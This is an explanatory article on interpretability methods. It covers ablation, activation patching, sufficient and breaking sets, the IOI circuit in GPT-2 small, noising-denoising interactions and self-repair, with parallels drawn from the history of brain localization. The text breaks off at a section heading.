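# How to tell whether a neural network behavior is distributed or localized

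## What "localized" and "distributed" mean

Researchers who study how a trained neural network produces its outputs call a behavior localized when they can point to a few parts of the network that produce it. They call it distributed when many parts seem to contribute a little, or when nobody can find the few that matter. "Distributed" therefore covers at least two situations, which have opposite consequences for anyone who wants to switch the behavior off. The behavior may need many parts at once, so that damage to almost any of them ruins it. Or the network may contain several spare copies of the mechanism, so that damage to any one copy leaves the behavior intact.

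### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP block. Leaving out normalization, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

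$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have written to it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. An MLP block works on each position separately and consists of neurons; each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number. The final stream is therefore a sum of contributions, which is why it makes sense to ask what would happen without one of them. At the end the model converts the stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

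Activations are the values a network computes for a particular prompt, while weights are the values set during training, which stay the same for every prompt.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper's main measure is the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Subtracting cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

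### Ablation and patching

Ablating a part of a network means replacing its activation with an uninformative value and then running the rest of the network. A transformer has no natural "off" value, so the experimenter has to choose one. The usual choices are zero, the part's average activation over a set of inputs, and its activation on a different input (resampling).

None of these is neutral. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the average activation as a constant offset. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the information that a name belongs in this position but not which name it is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both zeros and averages push the network too far from any state it could really be in. Resampled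 values avoid some of that, but they carry information about the wrong input, which can also disrupt the network.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes ablating an internal broadcast signal in three ways, using zeros, averages and resampling. On composition questions, the three methods gave similar results, with one model's score falling from 332 correct answers out of 512 to 117, 115 and 114. On local questions, zeros and averages changed the score by between −14 and +17 answers, whereas resampling lowered it by 8 to 76. Someone who used only resampling might well have concluded that local questions depend on the broadcast.

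Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same idea. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it, the experimenter needs three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on a prompt that lacks the relevant information, and a third run with an activation copied across from one of the others. The direction of copying matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it noising when corrupted activations go into a clean run, and denoising when clean activations go into a corrupted run. With noising one learns what the behavior cannot do without. With denoising one learns what is enough to bring it back. For either procedure, and for ablation too, the effect of replacing a set of parts $S$ on input $x$ is

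$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a measure such as the logit difference and $\tilde h$ stands for the replacement values.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

A claim that a behavior is localized or distributed refers to some unit, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a direction in activation space. The definitions below depend on the choice of unit, the set of inputs and the criterion for when the behavior has survived. A sufficient set is a set of units that preserves the behavior when the experimenter ablates all the others. Ablating all the units in a breaking set together destroys the behavior. Let $s$ be the size of the smallest sufficient set and $b$ the size of the smallest breaking set.

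Both notions have other names in the literature. A circuit is a subgraph of the model, made up of units and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behavior. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior on its own. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. The closest match to a breaking set is the "blocking-set" in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026). Reliability engineers have used both notions for much longer. *Trust a Few* (2026) explains that, in a fault tree, a minimal path set is a smallest collection of components whose functioning prevents a failure, and a minimal cut set is a smallest collection of events that together cause it.

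The sizes $s$ and $b$ constrain each other. Suppose that adding units never spoils a sufficient set, and that the behavior has either survived or not, with nothing in between. Then a set of units is breaking exactly when it includes at least one member of every sufficient set. If it missed some sufficient set completely, that set would still be there to do the job; if it hits all of them, nothing sufficient is left. Hadad and colleagues prove this relation for the smallest sets. Two consequences are useful:

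- If a network contains $m$ sufficient sets that share no members, then $b$ is at least $m$.
- If $s$ and $b$ are both small, then merging a smallest sufficient set with a smallest breaking set gives at most $s + b$ units that are both sufficient and breaking. That is a reasonable thing to mean by "localized".

Combining small and large values of $s$ and $b$ gives four cases, which can be used to organize the claims papers make. This taxonomy is not standard, and papers rarely report both numbers. The toy networks in the table have 1,000 units each, and removing any unit from a chain breaks that chain.

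| Case | Toy wiring | $s$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | One chain of 5 units | 5 | 1 |
| Jointly distributed | One chain of 400 units | 400 | 1 |
| Redundantly distributed | 20 separate chains of 5 units, any one of them enough | 5 | 20 |
| Dense | Any 200 units out of a certain 400 are enough | 200 | 201 |

The boundaries are a matter of degree, especially for redundancy. Wang and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the behavior. Its $b$ is only 2, yet removing one unit at a time never breaks the behavior. Redundant units also need not be active all the time. A backup is a unit that matters little in the intact model but more once another unit is removed. Self-repair is the broader term for later parts of a network offsetting some of the damage from ablating an earlier part.

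A chain behaves like a logical AND, and parallel copies behave like an OR. The sign of the interaction distinguishes them, where the interaction is the effect of ablating both units minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Suppose the intact logit difference is 3. In a two-unit AND, ablating either unit or both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is 3 − 6 = −3. In a two-unit OR, ablating either unit alone has no effect and ablating both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is +3. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that, when patching one input at a time, noising reveals both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

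Real networks violate the assumption that extra units never hurt. GPT-2 small, for example, has attention heads that push its output away from the correct name. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six units whose outputs the network combines by exclusive-or. The first unit alone gives the right answer. Adding the second makes the answer wrong, and adding the third, which cancels the second, makes it right again. A search that starts from these three units and tries deleting them one at a time will stop at three, because deleting any one of them makes the answer wrong, even though the first unit alone is enough. So the size of the circuit that such a search returns is an upper bound on $s$, possibly a loose one.

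*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) estimates both quantities for a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, taking single neurons and single channels of attention heads as the units, 46,080 in total. For a typical prediction, eight units at the final position were enough to produce the same token with all the others there set to zero, and removing thirteen changed it. Both numbers come from heuristic searches, so they are upper bounds, $s \le 8$ and $b \le 13$. This is extremely localized, but the result holds for one prediction at a time, with every other position in the text computing normally. Oskin also found that the choice of ablation value barely affected the removal test, where the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points. The choice matters far more for the sufficiency test, which overwrites nearly everything at the position.

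### Why the verdict depends on unit, inputs and tolerance

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position. Only the second figure makes the circuit sound localized. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks intact when they tested the circuit. In early checks, the model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP block except the first, but not after they removed all the blocks after the first together. They therefore showed only that the 26 heads are sufficient when the MLP blocks are also present.

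Connections raise the same problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits by keeping either every outgoing connection of the chosen units or only the connections that the search had selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection.

If the unit is coarse enough, every behavior counts as "localized", which makes the question trivial. For example, patching the entire residual stream after any one layer, at every position, always restores the clean output, because all later computation starts from it. A finer unit can make a behavior look either more localized or more distributed. Networks seem to represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, using overlapping directions (superposition), so a behavior could occupy one direction and still involve thousands of neurons. This is one motive for using sparse dictionaries, which are learned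 sets of features. Only a few features are active at once, and their weighted sum approximates the model's activations.

The inputs matter because patching picks up only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence traces the language, and may not reveal the components that recall the fact at all. Even small changes to the input can matter. Hadad and colleagues ran an ordinary sampling-based circuit search on four image classifiers, then checked whether each circuit stayed faithful throughout a small neighborhood of the inputs. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits did. Circuits guaranteed to be faithful throughout the neighborhood were only slightly larger, at about 16 units against 13 for handwritten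 digits. That experiment therefore supports the claim that a small circuit exists much more strongly than the claim that the search found the right one.

The number of components also depends on the tolerance. Oskin's eight units are enough to produce the right token, while 53 carry 90% of the net contribution to its score. If we ignore signs, so that contributions for and against the token no longer cancel, reaching 90% of the total takes 23,971 units, about half the model. The last two figures come from adding up contributions, not from testing whether those units are sufficient, but a paper could report any of the three as the number of components behind a prediction.

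Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the field's thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding. They also say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior. If the threshold were 95%, many behaviors that the field calls localized would not qualify.

### Carried, computed, stored

"The behavior is in layer 10" can mean that the relevant information passes through layer 10, that layer 10 computes it, or that the weights of layer 10 store what the model learned. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

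Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented example to show the gap between the first two. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Denoising that neuron alone restores the correct answer, so its output carries the necessary information. This doesn't show that the neuron computed all of it, because the patched-in activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". The same is true of any late unit, because its clean activation reflects everything upstream of it.

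Patching doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't directly test where an association is stored. In the toy model, the association might be stored in the neuron's weights, but testing this would require changing or removing those weights and checking whether the model still completes the phrase.

### The same dispute about brains

Physiologists argued about localization in the brain long before neural networks existed. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, Pierre Flourens held in 1824 that psychological processes have no separate locations in the cortex. In 1881, supporters and opponents of localization met at a medical congress in London. Friedrich Goltz had removed large pieces of cortex from dogs and reported that no such lesion completely paralyzed any muscle. David Ferrier had produced a wide variety of movements by stimulating the motor cortex. According to *A robust role for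 motor cortex*, he warned against generalizing from dogs to other animals.

In terms of $s$ and $b$, the two men were measuring different things. Stimulation is closer to denoising and gives evidence about what is sufficient to produce a movement, while lesions give evidence about what is necessary for it. The same brain can have a small $s$ and a large $b$.

Animals often recovered from such operations, and nineteenth-century researchers had two explanations. Some thought the lost tissue had a near duplicate, usually in the opposite hemisphere. Others thought areas with different functions took over the work. There are two similar explanations when ablating part of a language model has little effect on its behavior. Either the model already had a second copy of that part, or another part changed what it does in response to the ablation.

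In the best-known search for a location, the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats on mazes and cut out parts of their cortex to look for the trace of the memory. The effect depended on how much he removed, not on where he removed it. Lashley drew two principles from this, which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out the memory functions that other parts have lost. Mass action is the decline of a complex function in proportion to the extent of the injury.

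Equipotentiality resembles redundancy, while mass action seems closer to the dense case, with function lost gradually instead of at a threshold. Supporters of functional specialization, the opposing view, could point to areas such as Broca's, where a small injury can take away fluent speech and little else. Later they could also point to double dissociations, which are pairs of patients with opposite deficits. Even Lashley's own conclusion depended on the unit of analysis. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarizes him as holding that memories are distributed *within* functional areas of the cortex, which would make them localized at the scale of areas but distributed at smaller scales.

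### When an experiment discriminates

An experiment can distinguish between two hypotheses only if they predict different results. A result $E$ favors $H_1$ over $H_2$ by the ratio $P(E \mid H_1)/P(E \mid H_2)$. When that ratio is close to one, the result provides almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true, even if it looks dramatic.

Take the toy networks again. Someone ablates a single unit and the behavior disappears. This rules out the redundant and dense networks, where no single unit is breaking. It does not show that the behavior is localized, because the chain of 400 units would fail in exactly the same way. Someone else keeps five units, ablates the other 995 and finds the behavior intact. That rules out the chain of 400 and the dense network, and leaves the localized network and the one with 20 copies. Either result alone is ambiguous, but the pair is not. (Ablating all 1,000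 units in turn would also tell 5 critical units from 400. In a real model the effects come in degrees, and the count then depends on where one draws the line.)

Comparisons often leave out an important alternative explanation, that the model needs the ablated component for most tasks. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is a breaking set for the IOI task, but if the model needs that block for nearly everything it does, we learn little about IOI by ablating it. We therefore also need to measure specificity, which is whether the ablation harms the target behavior more than it harms others.

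It is also harder to show that a behavior is distributed than to show that it is localized. Finding one small sufficient set shows that $s$ is small, but showing that $s$ is large requires ruling out every small set, and 46,080 units form about a billion pairs alone. In practice, researchers search for a small sufficient set and report that they found none. They would get that result if the behavior were distributed, but also if it were localized and the search was weak or used the wrong kind of unit.

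## Ablating or patching one component at a time

In the most common interpretability experiment, researchers change one component, record the effect on the output, restore the component, and repeat with the next, which gives them a list of effects, one per component. An example with two components is enough to show what this list can and cannot establish.

### Two components, four networks

Suppose that components A and B and the output Y are all 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and that neither component influences the other. Y might copy A and ignore B, average the two, equal 1 only when both are 1 (A AND B), or equal 1 when at least one of them is (A OR B). The table shows how much Y falls when we noise a component (set it to 0 in the clean run) and how much Y rises when we denoise it (set it to 1 in the corrupted run).

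| Network | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network in which a third component, C, produced the behavior alone would give the same two zeros under noising as the OR network, so the zeros are not evidence for one network over the other.

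A large effect is also ambiguous, as it was for the chain of 400 units. Noising A lowers Y by 1 whether Y copies A or requires both A and B.

The average has no natural yes-or-no reading, so the result depends on the threshold for survival. Noising one component leaves Y at 0.5. If the behavior survives only when Y ≥ 0.75, either component alone is a breaking set and the network looks like an AND. If it survives when Y ≥ 0.4, either component alone is sufficient and the same network looks like an OR.

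Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the pattern in the table to classify the connections between components. They run a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label a connection AND if only the noising search keeps it, OR if only the denoising search keeps it, and ADDER if both keep it, as in the averaging network. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same rule.

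To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more. Removing a single OR connection did little, but the sorting nearly guarantees that result, because a connection gets the OR label partly by having little effect under noising. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. This is more convincing evidence for the labels, because the sorting didn't use those functions. The sorting does depend on the two searches keeping about the same number of connections, since otherwise some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

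### The gap between noising and denoising

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive an exact relation between the two single-component effects. Let $m$ be a component's output on the clean prompt and $m'$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the clean and corrupted values of everything that reaches the later layers without going through the component, which includes the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. The output measure is then some function $\Phi(r, m)$. Denoising the component changes it by

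$$D = \Phi(r', m) - \Phi(r', m'),$$

and noising it changes it by

$$N = \Phi(r, m) - \Phi(r, m').$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$N - D = \Phi(r, m) - \Phi(r, m') - \Phi(r', m) + \Phi(r', m') = I,$$

so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction, $N = D + I$. (Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that this comes from, calls $N$ the natural indirect effect and $D$ the pure indirect effect.) The interaction is the amount by which the component's effect grows when the rest of the network goes from its corrupted state to its clean one.

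For component A in the table, "the rest of the network" is just B. In the AND network $N = 1$ and $D = 0$, so $I = +1$. In the OR network $N = 0$ and $D = 1$, so $I = -1$. In the other two networks $N = D$, so $I = 0$.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define a cross-component interaction for a pair, which is the earlier ablation interaction (joint effect minus the sum of the single effects) computed by noising. In the table it is 1 − 2 = −1 for AND and 1 − 0 = +1 for OR. These signs are the opposite of those of $I$ because $I$ measures how A's effect changes as B goes from corrupted to clean, while the cross-component interaction measures how it changes as B goes from clean to corrupted. With only two components that don't influence each other, the two values are exact opposites. In a real network they may not be, because $I$ measures a component's interaction with everything else at once,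 while the cross-component interaction measures its interaction with one chosen partner as the rest of the run stays clean.

When is the interaction zero? Write the output measure as a function $\Psi(z)$ of the residual stream $z$ that the component writes to. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

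$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams in the four runs. So the interaction vanishes if the component or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It also vanishes if the two changes have separate, additive effects on the output, as they do when the later layers act as a linear map plus a constant. Otherwise its size depends on how far the prompts move the activations and how sharply the later computation curves.

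The toy networks differ in their curvature. Let $z = A + B$, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The averaging network computes $z/2$, a straight line. The OR network computes $\min(z, 1)$, which flattens out, and the AND network computes $\max(z - 1, 0)$, which bends upward. The interaction, $\Psi(2) - 2\Psi(1) + \Psi(0)$, is 0, −1 and +1, respectively. Two components can therefore form an "OR gate" without special wiring, by pushing a later neuron into the flat part of its response.

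### The IOI heads measured both ways

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised and denoised each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small across 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the original sentence but used three new, unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. The table shows five heads from the known circuit, with effects in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

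| Head | Function | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

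Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output. One of them, L9H9, has the largest denoising effect of any head in the model, yet noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Another, L9H6, has the second-largest denoising effect, but noising it *raises* the logit difference, so anyone who used only noising would conclude that this head hurts the model.

Conversely, denoising can miss components that noising finds. Induction heads help detect that a name has been repeated, and S-Inhibition heads use that information to make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. L8H6, an S-Inhibition head, ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising. Presumably this is because the corrupted prompt generally contains neither of the two names that the logit difference compares. Changing where the Name Movers attend can't help much if the correct name isn't there to copy.

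These are averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 circuit heads the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the size of its mean. The ranking for a single prompt could be quite different.

Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads were then pushing the output toward the wrong name. If the criterion is a fall of at least 4, the circuit is a breaking set but the full set of heads is not, which is a problem for any method that assumes that removing more parts does more damage.

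The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much as the choice between noising and denoising. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping the two names instead raised the correlation in GPT-2 small to 0.919. The correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The curvature formula predicts this, since similar prompts make $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small.

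The high correlations between noising and denoising may result from the choice of prompts and have little bearing on whether the network has redundant parts. When the names are swapped, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, so patching between them mostly misses the heads that detect repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda sensibly recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit. They also note that narrow changes help because denoising tends to find too little and noising too much.

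The sign of $I$ also doesn't identify which components a head interacts with. Three heads with clearly negative interactions looked like duplicates of the Name Movers, but their effect was about the same whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. Their negative $I$ reflected their relation to the rest of the network as a whole.

### Two pathways that ordinary behavior cannot separate

Researchers often choose between candidate circuits by asking which ones reproduce the model's output, and then taking the smallest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that this cannot work for the OR network. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish.)

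The input X is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Components A and B both copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The four candidate circuits are the empty circuit, A alone, B alone, and A and B together. A circuit's prediction is the network's output after the experimenter sets every component outside that circuit to 0.

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match ordinary behavior perfectly. For example, {A} outputs A OR 0, which equals X, so it is always right. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong with probability $p$. We therefore can't distinguish the first three circuits using data on ordinary behavior.

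A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B}, the only candidate that includes both pathways, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No further preference can break the tie unless it favors one component by name, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Intervening on single components resolves the problem. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't contain A. This eliminates {B}, and setting B to 1 eliminates {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts the network's output correctly in every case.

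The proof switches components on, but switching them off would also work here, even though noising found no effect in the OR row of the table. If A is set to 0 while X is 1, the network still outputs 1, whereas the circuit {A} would output 0. The null result is therefore the evidence against {A}. This inference requires a complete list of candidates, and the empty circuit must already have been ruled out. If the network might also contain a component C that produces the output alone, zero effects for A and B no longer show that either matters, and we have to switch them on instead.

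Adding more interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that it was obvious where to intervene in the example, but in a large network a spare pathway might work only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose it remains an open problem. The paper also distinguishes the effect of patching a component, which is well defined and measurable, from the claim that the component is the only place where the mechanism is located. Measuring the effect doesn't establish that claim if other pathways are also sufficient.

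### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation had already studied this problem, and Mueller (2024) applies one of their standard examples to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. This is overdetermination, in which several causes occur together and each is sufficient. The bottle would still have broken without one of the rocks, so removing one cause at a time makes it seem that neither had any effect. The OR network has the same structure.

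Now suppose Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's rock breaks nothing, but it would have if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. This is preemption, and backup heads are the usual example in language models. The terminology varies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also uses "overdetermination" for backup behavior, while *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines the term in the standard way, as causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

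Preemption is harder to detect than the four-network table suggests. In a modified OR network, B stays at 0 while A is active and switches on only if the input is clean and A is missing. Noising A alone has no effect because B takes over, and noising B alone has no effect because B was already at 0. Denoising A raises Y by 1, but denoising B does nothing because its clean activation is 0. Both single-component methods therefore miss B, and only noising A and B together shows that it matters.

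Mueller suggests going beyond denoising by forcing high activations into inactive components, as well as ablating active ones. In the modified network, setting B to 1 on the corrupted input would produce the output and reveal B's role. Head L10H2 in GPT-2 small looks somewhat like B. Its noising and denoising effects are both small, at 0.05 and 0.13, but after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers, its noising effect was 0.31.

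According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the preempting cause (A) and misses only the preempted one (B), but in the toy network it misses both. In real models, ablation can still detect a component because its replacement usually compensates only partly, as Heimersheim and Nanda also note. This is an empirical pattern and might not hold in a particular model.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of strict overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own. But partial redundancy can look complete on some datasets. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. The two would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions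 would show that they differ.

An effect of zero can also occur because dependence isn't always transitive: a component can affect a second component that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Similarly, if a hiker survives by ducking a rolling boulder, the hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but nobody would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Mueller found something comparable in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study of how the model continues numbered lists had found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing feeding into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's output, the measurements revealed its inputs: features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

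### What joint ablation adds, and what it costs

Ablating two components together shows how their effects interact, which single ablations can't show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowered the score for valid endings, relative to invalid ones, by 0.374. Ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. If the second block only processed the output of the first, ablating both should have lowered the score by less than the sum. The larger drop indicates that the blocks' functions overlap, but only partly, since each block also has a sizable effect alone.

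*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes the same comparison for pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and describes three of them as backups that can substitute for one another.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out how much single patches miss in an idealized case. The numbers $a$ and $b$ summarize the outputs of two components, with clean values $a_0$ and $b_0$, and patching the first component makes the second recompute to $b = ma + c$. Patching the first component therefore only produces states on that line, and patching the second only produces states with $a = a_0$. The product $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ is zero in all of these states, so adding any multiple of it to a theory of how the network's output depends on $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the theory's predictions for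 any single-component patch.

If the candidate theories are cubic polynomials in $a$ and $b$, they have 10 free coefficients. Single patches fix 7 combinations of these, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components instead of two, there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. This result depends on the connection being linear up to a constant. Through a softmax, the operation that produces attention weights, single patches miss no polynomial term.

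In 185 recorded runs from three real models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches were always sensitive to a difference between cubic theories, but often only weakly. In 171 of the runs, the predicted interaction term was more than ten times larger (in mean square) under joint patching than under single patching.

They then measured an interaction directly in the IOI circuit, using pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one Name Mover. They tested whether changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect on the output. When they forced the Name Mover's output to chosen values, its effect stayed nearly the same. The effect shifted by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest shift within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small shifts, but a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive.

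This is consistent with the large interactions in the table of IOI heads. Forcing the Name Mover's output prevents the S-Inhibition head from changing it, which is the main thing S-Inhibition heads are supposed to do. Most of the interaction between the two heads probably comes from the S-Inhibition head's influence on the Name Mover, not from how the model adds their outputs together.

Testing one pair takes only a few extra runs, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset with two or more members. A set of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ such subsets, which is 4 for three components and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

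Ablating components in pairs can also miss the mechanism. If three components are each sufficient for the behavior, ablating any one or two of them has no effect, and only ablating all three does. In the earlier toy network with 20 separate chains of 5 units, the smallest sets whose ablation breaks the behavior contain one unit from every chain. There are about $10^{14}$ such sets among about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 1,000, so random sampling would essentially never find one.

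Mueller considers exhaustive search over combinations of components intractable, even with fast approximations to patching, and suggests greedy search as a compromise. When components are redundant, the result of a greedy search depends on the order in which it tests them. In the OR network, removing A first changes nothing, so the search leaves A out and then finds that B is indispensable. If it had started with B, it would have reported A. Wang and colleagues avoided searching over combinations by ablating the Name Movers as a group, which they could do only because they had already worked out which heads shared that function.

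## Compensation after a component is removed

When Wang and colleagues ablated the three Name Mover heads of the IOI circuit together, GPT-2 small did the task almost as well as before. Other late heads had taken over some of the name copying, and they labeled eight of these Backup Name Movers. The experiment shows only what the network does after the ablation, so it doesn't establish that all eleven heads shared the computation beforehand. The eight backup heads might have been idle, doing the same job in parallel, or lowering the correct name's logit.

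### Measuring self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They had the model complete facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top token, ignoring anything later layers do with its output. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when they resample the layer's activation and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

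"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks had been lowering the score of the top token, and after the ablation many of them lowered it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which encourages networks to learn spare copies by switching off random parts during training.

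Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap between the two measures into a definition. For an ablated head,

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it removes that contribution, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

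"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports the effects of ablating individual attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. Across several families of models, removing many of the late heads led to self-repair, in which later components compensated for the loss. The self-repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the lost effect, so the model did better without the head.

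### Four explanations of the same number

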